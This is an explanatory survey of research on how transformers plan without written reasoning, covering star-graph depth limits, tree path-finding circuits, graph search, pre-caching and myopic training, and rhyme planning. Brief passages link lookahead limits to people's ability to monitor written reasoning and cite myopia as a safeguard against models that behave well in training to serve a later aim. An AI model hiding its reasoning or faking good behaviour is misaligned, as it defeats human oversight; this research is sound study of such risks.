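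OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, so Xu and colleagues instead prompted it with three solved graphs of the same shape and told it to answer without writing out its reasoning. Its average skill was 0.82 at depth five and 0.63 at depth six. It was above chance at depth seven but not at depth eight.

Without the solved examples, GPT-5.4 has a limit of five according to Xu and colleagues, but that is probably too low. At depth six with ten arms, it got 25 of 100 questions right, one short of the threshold. The threshold would have been about 13% with 2,048 questions, the number used to test the Qwen models. GPT-5.4 also missed the threshold with each of the smaller numbers of arms, but it beat the guessing rate with every number of arms. Its scores add up to about 207 correct answers out of 500. Guessing would average about 138 and would almost never reach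 207.

The figures three, five and seven are not directly comparable. The small transformer had to learn a method from the answers alone, while GPT-5.4 could draw on anything in its original training, perhaps including worked graph problems. GPT-5.4 also had to put its answer between two tags, so it wrote an opening tag before it named the node. The tag contains no information about the graph, but it gives the model extra positions in which to compute. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* ("CoT" means chain of thought, or written reasoning) reports that similar filler, ten counting tokens after the question, raised a later OpenAI model's accuracy on competition mathematics by about 2 percentage points, and 500 tokens raised it by about 12.

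### Signs of working backwards

To see how the small transformer solved the task, Xu and colleagues measured what share of the final position's attention to the links fell on the correct arm. If the network attended evenly to all the links, that share would be one in k.

On graphs with four or five arms, attention followed the path backwards, from the goal in the early layers to links closer and closer to the centre in later layers. Xu and colleagues did not find this order in the runs that failed.

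With two arms, the network solved the task perfectly, but its attention showed no pattern. The correct arm's share was 0.50, the same as if attention were split evenly. Xu and colleagues explain that with two arms the network can instead work by elimination, following either arm outwards and choosing the other if the first does not end at the goal. Following the wrong arm is as useful as following the right one, so we cannot tell from a share of 0.50 whether the network used elimination or another method. Graphs with two arms are the easiest to train on, but they are a poor choice for a researcher who wants a network that reliably works backwards.

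Even the clear patterns are only suggestive, because attention weights show where a position reads from but not what the network does with the information. Xu and colleagues looked only at the final position, so they could have missed computation elsewhere in the sequence. Activation patching would be a stronger test.

For the language models, the best evidence comes from their mistakes. Suppose the path is 4, 8, 2, 7, 11 and a model has learned to trace back only two links. Starting from 11, it reaches 7 and then 2, and answers 2 instead of 8. Xu and colleagues call this an on-path error, because 2 lies on the correct arm. A model guessing among the neighbours of the centre would never choose it. When they tested Qwen2.5-7B on graphs deeper than those it had trained on, 95% of its errors were on-path. Models that had failed to learn the task made no on-path errors.

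On-path errors can push a model's skill well below zero, so a model that has learned the strategy may score worse than one that guesses. They are also evidence for the backward method over the forward one. A network that followed all the arms outwards would have to remember where each began, and if it ran out of steps, it would have no obvious reason to name a node halfway along the right arm. Larger models made a smaller proportion of on-path errors. Xu and colleagues suggest that these models learn several strategies at once, but they did not test this.

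### Finding a strategy and carrying it out

To separate failures to find a strategy from failures to carry it out, Xu and colleagues trained each language model on the hardest setting it could learn, then tested it on graphs up to depth ten. Qwen3-32B, trained only at depth five, stayed above chance up to depth eight, but it performed at chance when trained directly at depth six. The limit at depth five is therefore a limit on the strategies that training can find from final answers alone. The model can carry out a strategy at greater depths, though the on-path errors show that execution has a limit too.

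The small transformer's three-step limit is also far below what its design allows. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) shows how to set the weights of an L-layer transformer so that it looks 1 + 2^(L − 3) steps ahead while searching a graph, which is 33 steps for eight layers. The paper also proves that training can reach this solution, but only with suitably chosen examples of written reasoning, which Xu and colleagues deliberately withheld.

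When they instead trained the models to write out the nodes from the goal back to the first node, the language models learned graphs of depth 20 within about 20 updates to their weights. The strategy is therefore easy to teach, but as with Bachmann and Nagarajan's reversed paths, this success does not show that a model could chain the lookups internally.

In another experiment, Xu and colleagues first taught the small transformer to write the whole backward path, then removed the written nodes one by one, starting from the goal, so that the network had to work out more of the path internally. On graphs with two arms, it learned to plan six steps ahead without writing anything. With three or more arms it got no further than three, as before, and at depth seven it got every answer wrong. Teaching the strategy doubled how far ahead the small network could plan, but only on two-arm graphs, where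 elimination is also possible, which makes it harder to say what the network learned.

A different architecture may help a model learn the strategy without being taught it. *The Depth Ceiling* concerns ordinary transformers, in which each layer has its own weights and must learn its own part of the chain. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) compares five kinds of model, including two that feed their internal activations back in as input and so apply the same weights repeatedly. These two learned without seeing any intermediate steps, and did best on problems deeper than those in training. Interventions on the activations of one of them showed that it passed intermediate results from one round to the next and reused them. This fits Bachmann and Nagarajan's remark that a network predisposed to repeat one operation would have far fewer combinations to try.

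### Tasks with hints, and newer models

A partly correct method earns no credit on the star graph. A network that can join four of the five links on an arm scores no better than one that can join none, so training does not reinforce the four. Many other problems reward partial progress. A chess player who looks two moves ahead, for example, will usually beat one who looks one move ahead. Ordinary training data also contain a mix of short and long problems. On such tasks, a network might learn to look further ahead than it could on the star graph. But it could also score well with less lookahead, so a high score would be weaker evidence of planning. The ceiling applies most directly to problems with neither partial credit nor easier versions to practise on. Xu and colleagues leave open how common such problems are.

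They infer that if this limit on how many steps ahead a model can plan also applies beyond graphs, models may have to write out complex reasoning, which would let people monitor it.

Results on other tasks show that the number of steps a model can manage depends heavily on what each step involves. *The Depth Ceiling* supplies every link in the prompt. But in January 2026, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tested models on questions that required them to recall each link from memory, such as naming the element whose atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step ones right. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions.

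By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could manage more steps. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, tested it on 24 prompts and checked that it used no reasoning tokens. In one question, the model had to recall which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time, while GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, was right 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade only as the capital furthest down the Danube, Astra's accuracy fell to 70% and Sol's to zero. When Astra also had to identify the Danube from Einstein's birthplace, it was right 20% of the time. Subramani roughly estimates that Astra can do four to five steps and Sol two to three, at least when some of the facts are obscure.

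Chained lookups are closer to the star graph. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, Astra answered all 1,000 chained-lookup questions correctly without written reasoning, including chains of ten lookups, while GPT-5.5 got 63% right. Ten lookups is more steps than GPT-5.4 managed on the star graph, but the tasks may not be equally hard. A chain of lookups presumably tells the model where to start and which way to go, whereas on the star graph the model has to work out that it should start from the goal. Astra's results also varied widely between tasks. It solved 78% of chess puzzles, up from 34% for GPT-5.5, but only 31% of sudoku puzzles, up from 25%.

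Part of Astra's advantage may come from its design. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), it uses looped transformers, which pass the activations through the same layers more than once. Subramani suspects looping gives the model several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. If the report is right, one forward pass of Astra contains more rounds of computation than it has layers, and a ceiling measured on ordinary transformers may not apply to it.

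## Path-finding in trees: what the search looks like inside the network

The evidence that networks work backwards on the star graph comes mainly from their attention patterns and the kinds of mistakes they make. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) traced in far more detail how a network they had trained finds paths in trees. A tree branches out from a single node, the root. Every other node has exactly one parent, and a node without children is a leaf.

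The researchers generated random 16-node trees in which each node has at most two children. The network receives the 15 links in shuffled order, then a randomly chosen leaf as the goal, then the root, and has to write the path from the root to the goal. It is a transformer with 1.2 million weights and six layers, each with one attention head (the unit that moves information between positions). After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees. Memorisation cannot explain this, since there are about 21 trillion ways to label even an unbranched chain of 16 nodes.

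At every fork on the path, the right choice depends on links further down, as it does at the centre of a star graph. Yet ordinary next-token training worked here. Frydenlund's account suggests this is because a path through a tree often passes several forks, and choosing correctly near the goal takes fewer lookups than choosing correctly near the root, so the training includes easier versions of the hardest step.

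### Climbing from the goal to the root

Consider a smaller tree with root 4 and goal 7:

4 → 8 and 4 → 9

8 → 2 and 8 → 5

2 → 7

9 → 1

The network has to write 4, 8, 2, 7, and its first choice is between 8 and 9.

Each link appears in the input as two tokens, the parent and then the child. As in the two-layer transformer that Huang and colleagues analysed, the first layer copies the parent to the child's position, so for a link from 2 to 7, the position of the 7 holds both numbers. The same layer copies the goal to the last position, where the network makes its prediction.

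The second layer finds the link whose child is 7 and copies its parent, 2, to the last position. The third layer does the same for 2 and copies 8, and the fourth copies 4, the path's current node. The last position now holds the route from the goal up to the root, and the network outputs 8, the node just below the root. It then repeats the process to choose between 2 and 5. Brinkmann and colleagues call this backward chaining. The first layer only prepares the links, so the other five can climb at most five levels.

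The researchers trained simple probes to test this account of where the information is. The table gives the probes' F1 scores, which reach 1 only if a probe finds every correct item and no wrong ones.

| What the probe reads | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Both nodes of a link, at the child's position | 0.11 (input) | 1.00 (layer 1) |
| Both nodes of a link, at the parent's position | 0.13 (input) | 0.19 (layer 1) |
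| The goal, at positions on the path | 0.03 (input) | 1.00 (layer 1) |
| Children of the current node | 0.48 (layer 5) | 0.98 (layer 6) |
| Which of those children are leaves | 0.50 (layer 5) | 0.96 (layer 6) |

The parent's position never holds the whole link because information in this network flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, and the parent comes first.

### Testing the explanation by swapping activations

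Probes cannot show that the network uses this information, so Brinkmann and colleagues used a stricter test, described in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*. An explanation of a network implies that some activations are interchangeable. If the third layer's head only supplies the node two links above the goal, its output should be the same for any tree in which that node is 8, however else the trees differ. They ran the network on a second tree with 8 in that position, copied the head's output into the run on the first tree, and measured how much worse the network performed. Ordinary activation patching can show that a head matters, but this test checks a specific claim about what the head contributes.

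They scored the result as the share of the network's performance that survives the swap:

share recovered = (loss after swap − loss from guessing) / (normal loss − loss from guessing)

For paths of up to five links, the share was close to 100% for every head. Only a score that high is convincing, because the baseline is a network that guesses uniformly among all 35 tokens in the vocabulary, which gives a loss of 3.56. A network that guessed only between the two children at a fork would have a loss of 0.69, so it would already recover about 80% if the normal loss is near zero.

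On longer paths, the explanation still fitted the heads in the first four layers, but swapping the outputs of the last two heads made the network confidently wrong. Those two heads must be doing something other than climbing one more level of the tree.

### What the network does when the goal is too far away

The network also climbs from other nodes. It uses input positions whose contents it no longer needs, such as commas or parent tokens it has already copied elsewhere, as working memory. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. At each one, the network climbs from a different starting point than the goal. The goal comes after the list of links, so the starting nodes cannot depend on it. Each position's starting node is mostly fixed. Position 36, for example, usually starts from node 6.

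The last layers then merge these partial paths with the main one. Suppose the network has climbed from the goal G through C to B, and a register token holds a path from B through E to A. The last position can copy that path to reach A, instead of looking up E and A one at a time.

A probe could read the expected partial paths from the register tokens after the fourth layer, with an F1 score of 0.93. The researchers also replaced the activations at these positions with those from other trees. This had no effect on performance for paths of up to four links and very little for paths of five, but made it considerably worse for longer ones. The network therefore relies on the stored partial paths to find longer paths. It is less clear how it finds where two paths overlap and joins them, and *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (2025) notes that Brinkmann and colleagues did not explain the exact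 circuit.

The network also has a fallback rule that favours children of the current node that are not leaves. The heads in the last two layers read every link except those leading out of the current node. Each link they read raises the score of its parent and lowers the score of its child. Suppose the path in the small tree has reached 8. The link 2 → 7 raises the score of 2, while no link that the heads read changes the score of 5, so the rule favours 2. That is right if the goal is 7 but wrong if it is 5, because the rule ignores the goal. At the root, the rule raises the scores of both 8 and 9, so it can't show which one leads to the goal.

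This crude rule works best on long paths, where it is most needed. A path of ten links takes up 11 of the 16 nodes, which leaves five for side branches. If the path has five forks, every wrong turn leads straight to a leaf.

Brinkmann and colleagues repeated the swapping test but let the last two heads keep reading the original links and register tokens. The network then recovered most of its performance on paths of every length. This is weaker evidence for the fuller account than it might seem, because the test leaves intact the signals that the extra mechanisms use.

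The network learned from shuffled lists, but the researchers analyzed it only on lists ordered from the links nearest the leaves up to the root. Their preliminary observations suggested that other orders lead to small variations, such as different register tokens.

### Merging sets of reachable nodes

Backward chaining in a tree involves no choices, because each node has only one parent, so *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* describes trees as largely not requiring genuine search. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) studied directed graphs without cycles in which a node can have several parents, so working backwards can also lead to dead ends. The network receives the links, a start and a goal, and has to name the next node on a path from the start to the goal.

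Saparov and colleagues rated each graph by its lookahead, the number of steps a network has to search. This is the length of the path to the goal or of the longest wrong branch, whichever is shorter, because a network can also rule out a branch by following it to its end. Randomly generated graphs usually have a lookahead of one or two, so a network can do very well on them without learning to search far.

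To prevent this, the researchers built *balanced* graphs, in which every lookahead was equally common. They began with a chain of the chosen length from the start to the goal and added wrong branches at least as long. This still left clues, because the start was the only node with no link leading into it and every other node had exactly one. They therefore added a chain leading into the start in many of the graphs, connected further nodes at random, and shuffled the labels.

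They then trained six-layer networks on 883 million graphs of up to 41 nodes. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on new graphs.

| Training graphs | Random graphs | Lookahead 4 | Lookahead 5 | Lookahead 12 | Lookahead 16 | Lookahead 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 99 | 93 | 26 | 40 | 50 | 49 |
| Stars of mixed sizes | 65 | 99 | 100 | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| Balanced | 99 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
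| Balanced, lookahead up to 12 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 49 |

The network trained on random graphs has excellent accuracy in the first column but fails at a lookahead of five. Its accuracy later rises to about 50% only because guessing becomes easier. At a lookahead of 20, a graph of 41 nodes has room for just one wrong branch, so guessing is right half the time.

To find out how the networks searched, Saparov and colleagues altered attention weights one at a time and noted which changes affected the answer. They then changed node labels and erased position information in the input to see what each important weight depended on. From this they reconstructed how information travelled from the input to the answer.

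Researchers found that the network searches from every node at once. Each node's position stores a set of nodes connected to it, and each layer merges sets that overlap. A position that covers four links can copy the set stored four links back and so cover eight. The number of links covered can therefore double with every layer, whereas backward chaining adds one link per layer.

One network came close to this ideal on paths of nine links. Its first two layers mostly copied from one link back, its third from two links back and its fourth from four, which together cover eight links. But the networks did not always merge the largest sets available. Saparov and colleagues use this to explain why training on lookaheads of up to 12 did not carry over to 16. The network had more layers than it needed for the shorter problems, so training did not favor making each merge as large as possible.

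In the network trained on all the balanced graphs, an unbroken series of merges brought every node on the path into the final position in at least 92% of the graphs examined, compared with at most 5% in an untrained network. The method clearly distinguishes a trained network from an untrained one, but it does not establish that the merges produce the answer. In the network trained on random graphs, it also found a complete series of merges in 88% of graphs with a lookahead of five, yet that network answered only 26% of such questions correctly. Information about the whole path evidently reached the final position in many cases where the network still chose the wrong node.

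Learning became less reliable as the graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on graphs with maximum sizes ranging from 8 to 50 nodes, using 14 random starting points for each maximum size. The share that learned the task fell almost to zero at the largest sizes. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, networks with 60 million weights learned the task no more reliably than networks with 0.9 million. Letting networks write out their search made the task easier to learn, but they still had trouble with larger graphs.

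The researchers conclude that greater scale is unlikely to produce robust search, although they allow that much larger models might behave differently. Their largest network is tiny by the standards of language models, so the experiment provides little evidence about models of that size. Xu and colleagues did find that larger pretrained models could look further ahead on star graphs, but only by a few steps.

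### Why training sometimes favours a shortcut

The leaf rule appears when the network has too few layers to finish backward chaining. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, offer a theory that may explain this. In their task, a network has to decide which pairs of nodes in a graph are connected by a path. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can do this perfectly as long as no two connected nodes are more than 3^L links apart, which is nine links for two layers. The range triples with each layer because a node can attend to any node whose known surroundings overlap its own and copy that node's surroundings.

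When a training graph contains connected nodes that are further apart than the network's range, the correct method cannot find the connection. A rule of thumb can still reduce the loss by predicting that two nodes with many links are connected. Ye and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that training on enough of these graphs strengthens the rule of thumb, while training on graphs within the network's range suppresses it.

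Their experiments support this. An ordinary two-layer transformer trained on random graphs of 20 nodes was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but got nearly everything wrong on a graph made of two separate chains of ten nodes. Each chain is nine links long, so the network had enough layers to handle it. When the researchers removed training graphs with distances above nine, the same kind of network solved the chains.

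Training graphs that were too easy also caused failures. A one-layer network that could in principle cover three links did not learn to do so when it trained only on distances of up to two. A researcher who wants a toy task to produce a particular strategy should therefore make the hardest training problems close to the limit of what that strategy can solve in the network, and include few beyond that limit.

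### What a proof about trees adds

In *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that training on Brinkmann's task is guaranteed to find the lookup for a one-layer transformer that writes out its steps, starting from the goal.

At each step, the network compares the current node with the child in every link. Training raises the score for a match, α, and leaves the other scores near zero. With n other entries to attend to, the share of attention on the correct link is

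e^α / (e^α + n)

For n = 31, this is 83% when α is 5 and 99.9% when α is 10. The network then copies the parent from that link and repeats the process. Since the rule depends only on whether two labels match, it also works on trees of shapes and sizes absent from training.

The network first writes the path from the goal up to the root, then reverses it to give the path from root to goal. This takes two attention heads. One finds the next node, and the other tracks whether the network is still climbing and switches direction at the root. Yang and colleagues designed the heads to have these separate roles. They fixed some of the weights so that the first head could output only nodes and the second only a signal for the current direction, and they included the correct signal at every step of the training answers. They proved that, with this setup, each head learns where to attend during training.

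The proof makes it less surprising that Brinkmann's network learned a general rule from a tiny fraction of the possible trees. It does not explain how the network learned to chain five lookups inside a single forward pass, because in Yang's setting the network writes out the path instead of using extra layers. The proof also assumes idealised representations of the nodes.

### Different methods for the same requirement

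| Method | What each further layer adds | Reach with six layers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward chaining | One link above the goal | 5 links | Needs as many layers as links |
| Merging reachable sets | Up to double the distance | 32 links if every layer doubles it | Hard to learn on large graphs |
| Leaf rule | Nothing | 1 link | Ignores the goal |

Both tasks require information about distant nodes, which a network can gather in more than one way. Brinkmann's network combines all three ideas by climbing from the goal, merging partial paths when the climb is too short, and falling back on the leaf rule. One of Saparov's networks searched backwards from the goal, while another, trained on shorter lookaheads, seemed to search backwards in some layers and forwards in others.

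A designer can still narrow the options. Saparov's hardest graphs require a lookahead of 20, far more than six layers can cover by climbing one link at a time, so backward chaining alone can't solve them. The set-up may also affect which method the network learns. Saparov and colleagues let every position read every other, including the goal, whereas most positions in Brinkmann's network had to do their computation before the goal appeared. Nobody has varied these features one at a time to see which determines the method.

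It is uncertain whether language models search in either way. Brinkmann and colleagues leave the question open, and their task is simpler than ordinary language because each node has its own token. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) examines four models from the Qwen3, Llama-3.1 and Mistral families on short logic problems. These models send information through tokens that mark boundaries in the text, which resembles the use of register tokens. But the problems take only one or two steps, too few to show whether the models would build partial paths in parallel and merge them.

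## The delayed sine task: computing now what is needed only later

The network that Brinkmann and colleagues trained on trees built partial paths before it had seen the goal. These paths do not help to predict the next link in a shuffled list, so it is not obvious why training on next-token prediction would produce them. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) studied how such preparation arises and whether language models do it too.

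Earlier research had found that a language model's activations at one position contain information about tokens several places ahead. Wu and his co-authors distinguish two explanations. The first, *pre-caching*, is that the network computes something at one position because it will be useful later, even if it is irrelevant to the current output. The second, *breadcrumbs*, is that the network computes only what helps with the current output, and later positions happen to benefit from the same information. For example, a model might work out that a text is about cooking in order to predict the word "oven", and can then use that information in every later sentence.

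### The task and two ways to solve it

At each position n, the network receives a random number xₙ, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a switch zₙ that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It has to output

yₙ = zₙ × [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) × xₙ

The network copies the current input when the switch is off, and adds up sin(10x) over the previous ten inputs x when it is on. The current output never includes sin(10xₙ), so computing it at position n is useful only for the next ten positions, and only if the switch is on at one of them. If the switch is on with probability p at each position, the chance that it is off at all ten is (1 − p)^10, which is 35% when p is 0.1 and 90% when p is 0.01.

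A two-layer transformer could use pre-caching by computing sin(10xₙ) in its first layer at every position. The second layer's attention then adds up the ten previous sines, and its perceptron outputs either that sum or the current input, depending on the switch.

The network could instead prepare nothing and have the second layer fetch the ten raw inputs and compute all ten sines at once, but this is much harder. An attention head returns a weighted average of what it reads. This works well for adding sines that are already computed, but averaging the raw inputs destroys the information needed to compute their sines. The network also has only two heads per layer, and its perceptron would have to compute a function of ten variables instead of one.

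Wu and colleagues therefore expected brute force to do much worse in a network of the same size, but they did not prove it. They cite a mathematical result in which the guaranteed accuracy of a perceptron falls exponentially as the number of inputs grows. That result is an upper bound on the error, so it does not rule out a network that does better. A sum of ten separate sines is also much simpler than most functions of ten variables, since a perceptron could handle each input separately with roughly ten times as many units as one sine needs. A wide enough network with more heads could presumably manage without pre-caching, so pre-caching is strictly necessary here only for small networks, if at all.

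### Myopic training

Instead of relying on this argument, the researchers trained a second network that had no incentive to prepare. Suppose the switch is on at position 12. The error there depends partly on what the network computed at positions 2 to 11. Ordinary training traces the error back through attention to those positions and adjusts the weights so that they supply something more useful. The full training signal is a sum over positions:

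signal = Σᵢ (effect of the computation at i on the loss at i + its effect on all later losses)

*Myopic training* drops the second term. The network can still read from earlier positions and learn what to extract from them, but a later error can no longer change what those positions compute. Any help they give is therefore breadcrumbs. The *myopia gap* measures how much this costs:

myopia gap = lowest loss of a myopic model − lowest loss of any model

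Researchers estimate it by training one network each way and comparing their losses. Wu and colleagues proved that myopic training produces a model that does as well as it can at each position, given what earlier positions supply. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which real networks do not have.

Alignment researchers had already discussed myopia as a possible safeguard against models that behave well in training to serve some later aim. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that ordinary training does not produce myopia, because it rewards a transformer for accuracy over the whole sequence. Wu and his co-authors suggest that a myopic model might be easier to understand, since everything it computes would serve the next token. The myopia gap then measures how much accuracy is lost in exchange for that simplicity.

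### What the networks learned

The researchers trained both kinds of network on 30 million sequences of 64 positions for each value of p. The table shows the loss, which grows with the size of the error. The researchers divided the loss by p because only that share of the outputs involves sines. A model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26.

| p | Sines never needed | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
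|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

Networks with ordinary training nearly solved the task, even when nine out of ten of the sines they prepared were never used. The myopic networks did little better than always answering zero. When p was 1 they did no better, probably because the current input never affects the current output when the switch is always on, so myopic training doesn't teach the network even to keep the input available for later positions.

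Linear probes on the ordinary network found the quantities that pre-caching requires, in the expected order:

| Where the probe reads | What it finds at position n |
|---|---|
| Before the first layer | The input xₙ, but no sines |
| After the first layer | sin(10xₙ), but none of the earlier sines |
| After the second layer | sin(10xₙ) and the sines of the previous ten inputs |

After the second layer, the ten earlier sines all lay along a single direction in the activations, as expected if the network stores only their sum. The linear probes could not have computed the sines themselves, because they can only add up weighted activations and the correlation between x and sin(10x) is below 10^−20. The myopic network's activations looked more like a crude version of brute force.

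The probes show only that the sines are present. The comparison with the myopic network adds evidence that the ordinary network succeeds because of them. The two networks had the same design and data, and differed only in whether training could reward computing values before they were needed.

This is also stronger evidence that the task requires the strategy than a designer's argument would be. A designer has to think of every alternative and rule it out, and can easily miss one, as happened with the two-step task. Training the myopic network searches for alternatives, including any the designer missed, and here it found none that worked.

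The control is still not a proof. As on the star graph, a method may exist that training fails to find, and myopic training might be worse at finding solutions of any kind. One way to check the second possibility is to try myopic training on problems that may not need preparation.

### Multiplication and ordinary text

Wu and colleagues did this with multiplication. They trained networks with the 12-layer GPT-2 Small architecture on 10 million problems with numbers of up to eight digits. The table shows the percentage of answers with every digit correct.

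| Digits in the two numbers | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 8 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 and 5 | 100 | 70 |
| 7 and 4 | 96 | 60 |
| 4 and 8 | 99 | 26 |

Myopic training matched ordinary training whenever one of the numbers had at most three digits, so it is not generally broken. It did worse on harder problems, where the network presumably has to start working out the answer before it writes the first digit.

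In another experiment, the researchers padded the numbers with extra zeros. The ordinary network did better with more padding, evidently because it used the extra positions for computation, as large language models seem to do with filler tokens. The myopic network did worse, with its accuracy on two five-digit numbers falling from 39% to 5% when the padded length increased from five digits to ten. Wu and his co-authors suggest that it gained nothing from the zeros and had more trouble finding the relevant digits among them.

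The gap was much smaller on ordinary text. The researchers trained GPT-2 Small from scratch both ways on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. On a sample of text from books, the loss was 4.67 with ordinary training and 4.77 with myopic training. A difference of 0.10 means the myopic model typically gave the correct token about 10% less probability. The researchers conclude that breadcrumbs account for most of what a small language model passes forward.

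A small gap shows that a model can do nearly as well without preparing for later tokens, but a particular model might still prepare. A further experiment tested this with another network, which read its past activations from the ordinary GPT-2 so that it could use all its own computation for the next token. This network predicted slightly better than the ordinary GPT-2, which suggests that the ordinary model gives up a little accuracy on the next token to help predict later ones.

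To test whether model size matters, the researchers used Pythia language models with between 14 million and 2.8 billion weights. From 70 million weights upwards, the gap grew with model size, and they describe pre-caching as no longer negligible at 2.8 billion. This evidence is weaker than the GPT-2 comparison because the models were not trained from scratch, which would have taken too much data for the larger ones. The researchers instead took Pythia models that had already been through ordinary training and trained them further on 10 million short passages. Some of the gap may therefore come from myopic training disrupting a model that already relies on preparation. A model trained myopically from the start might have found other ways to do well.

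Passages of 64 tokens also give the model few later tokens to prepare for. And since the gap is an average over all tokens, it could hide preparation that matters only occasionally, such as choosing a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it.

### Later measurements

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) repeated the comparison with a four-layer network trained on simple children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap of 0.76 is far larger than GPT-2's, although the network is much smaller, so model size cannot be the only factor.

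Part of the difference may come from how the two groups blocked the training signal. In the GPT-2 experiments, a later error could still adjust the weights that extract information from earlier positions. Rofin and colleagues describe a version that also blocks this, which would make it harder for the network to learn what to look up.

They also found that myopic training prevents networks from learning some ordinary mechanisms. In one toy task, a two-layer network reads a random sequence and then has to produce the token that most often followed the letter A. The natural solution is for the first layer to record at each position whether the previous token was A, and for the second layer to gather the positions where it was. This record doesn't help predict the next random token, so myopic networks never learned the task. The first layer of Brinkmann's network did something similar when it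 copied each parent node to its child's position. Routine steps like these contribute to the myopia gap, so a large gap doesn't necessarily mean that a network plans.

Besides pre-caching and breadcrumbs, seemingly useless information can appear through what Rofin and his co-authors call *circuit sharing*. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation that helps at some positions may also run at others where it does not help. Circuit sharing cannot explain the prepared sines, because sin(10xₙ) is useless for the current output at every position.

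For a larger model, they turned to Google's Gemma 2 2B and used a tool that splits its activations into thousands of separate features. They removed one feature at a time and compared the effect on later tokens with the effect on the next one:

ratio = total change in predictions of later tokens / change in prediction of the next token

A high ratio suggests pre-caching. Features with unusually high or low ratios were more often related to code, mathematics or the structure of text. The researchers then trained a linear predictor to guess tokens up to five places ahead from the model's activations, and found that it relied less on features with high ratios. They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It is good evidence that the information the predictor can read about future tokens comes mostly from features that serve the next token. But a model can compute something useful for a later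 token without revealing that token, as with the note about the letter A, so the finding does not show that Gemma does little pre-caching.

This also limits what we can learn from studies that measure how much information about later tokens a probe can read. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that this information fades steadily with distance in text generated from a grammar but stays comparatively high in path-finding tasks. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, 2026) describes precise planning as short-sighted in models that write out their reasoning. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier work that how much a probe can read about the future depends on the task and the distance. None of these measurements separates pre-caching from breadcrumbs, because both leave information about the future in the activations.

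If preparation competes with predicting the next token, giving each job its own place in the network should help. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* by inserting an extra position after every token. The network predicts the next token at the extra position and uses the original position mainly to store information for later. This lowered the loss by 0.042 in a model with 53 million weights and by 0.068 in one with 1.68 billion.

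Most of the increase with size, which resembles the trend in the Pythia models, comes from having extra positions rather than from separating the two jobs. Monea and colleagues also trained networks that had the extra positions but used them for both jobs. These improved by 0.021 at the smallest size and 0.048 at the largest, so separating the jobs added only about 0.02 at all five sizes. The conflict between predicting the next token and preparing for later ones seems real but small, and it does not grow over this range. The amount of preparation could still grow, since a larger model may have room to prepare more without predicting the next token any worse.

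## Rhymes and articles: planning ahead in ordinary language models

GPT-2's small myopia gap suggests that a model gains far less from preparing for later words in ordinary text than it does in the delayed sine task. But preparation could still help in a few places, such as before a rhyme at the end of a line.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a model can write the second line of a rhyming couplet. If the first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a model that plans picks an ending such as "rabbit" before it starts the second line, then chooses words that lead to it. A model that improvises writes one word at a time and looks for a rhyme only when it reaches the end. Improvising is riskier because there may be no rhyming word that makes sense at that point, but it often works, and the finished couplet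 does not reveal which method produced it.

Recent work on planning in ordinary language models starts from a result about Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how the model completed a couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They used a tool that breaks the model's activations into features, each of which tends to represent one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline token that ends the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the words before the rhyme to suit the new ending. The researchers could also make the line end in "green", which does not rhyme, by inserting that concept.

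In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call these examples persuasive but note that they are few and come from one closed model that outsiders cannot examine. Later studies therefore used open models, whose activations anyone can read and change.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for latent planning. *Forward planning* means an internal representation of a word causes the model to produce that word later, not just as the next token. *Backward planning* means the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that make the later one fit.

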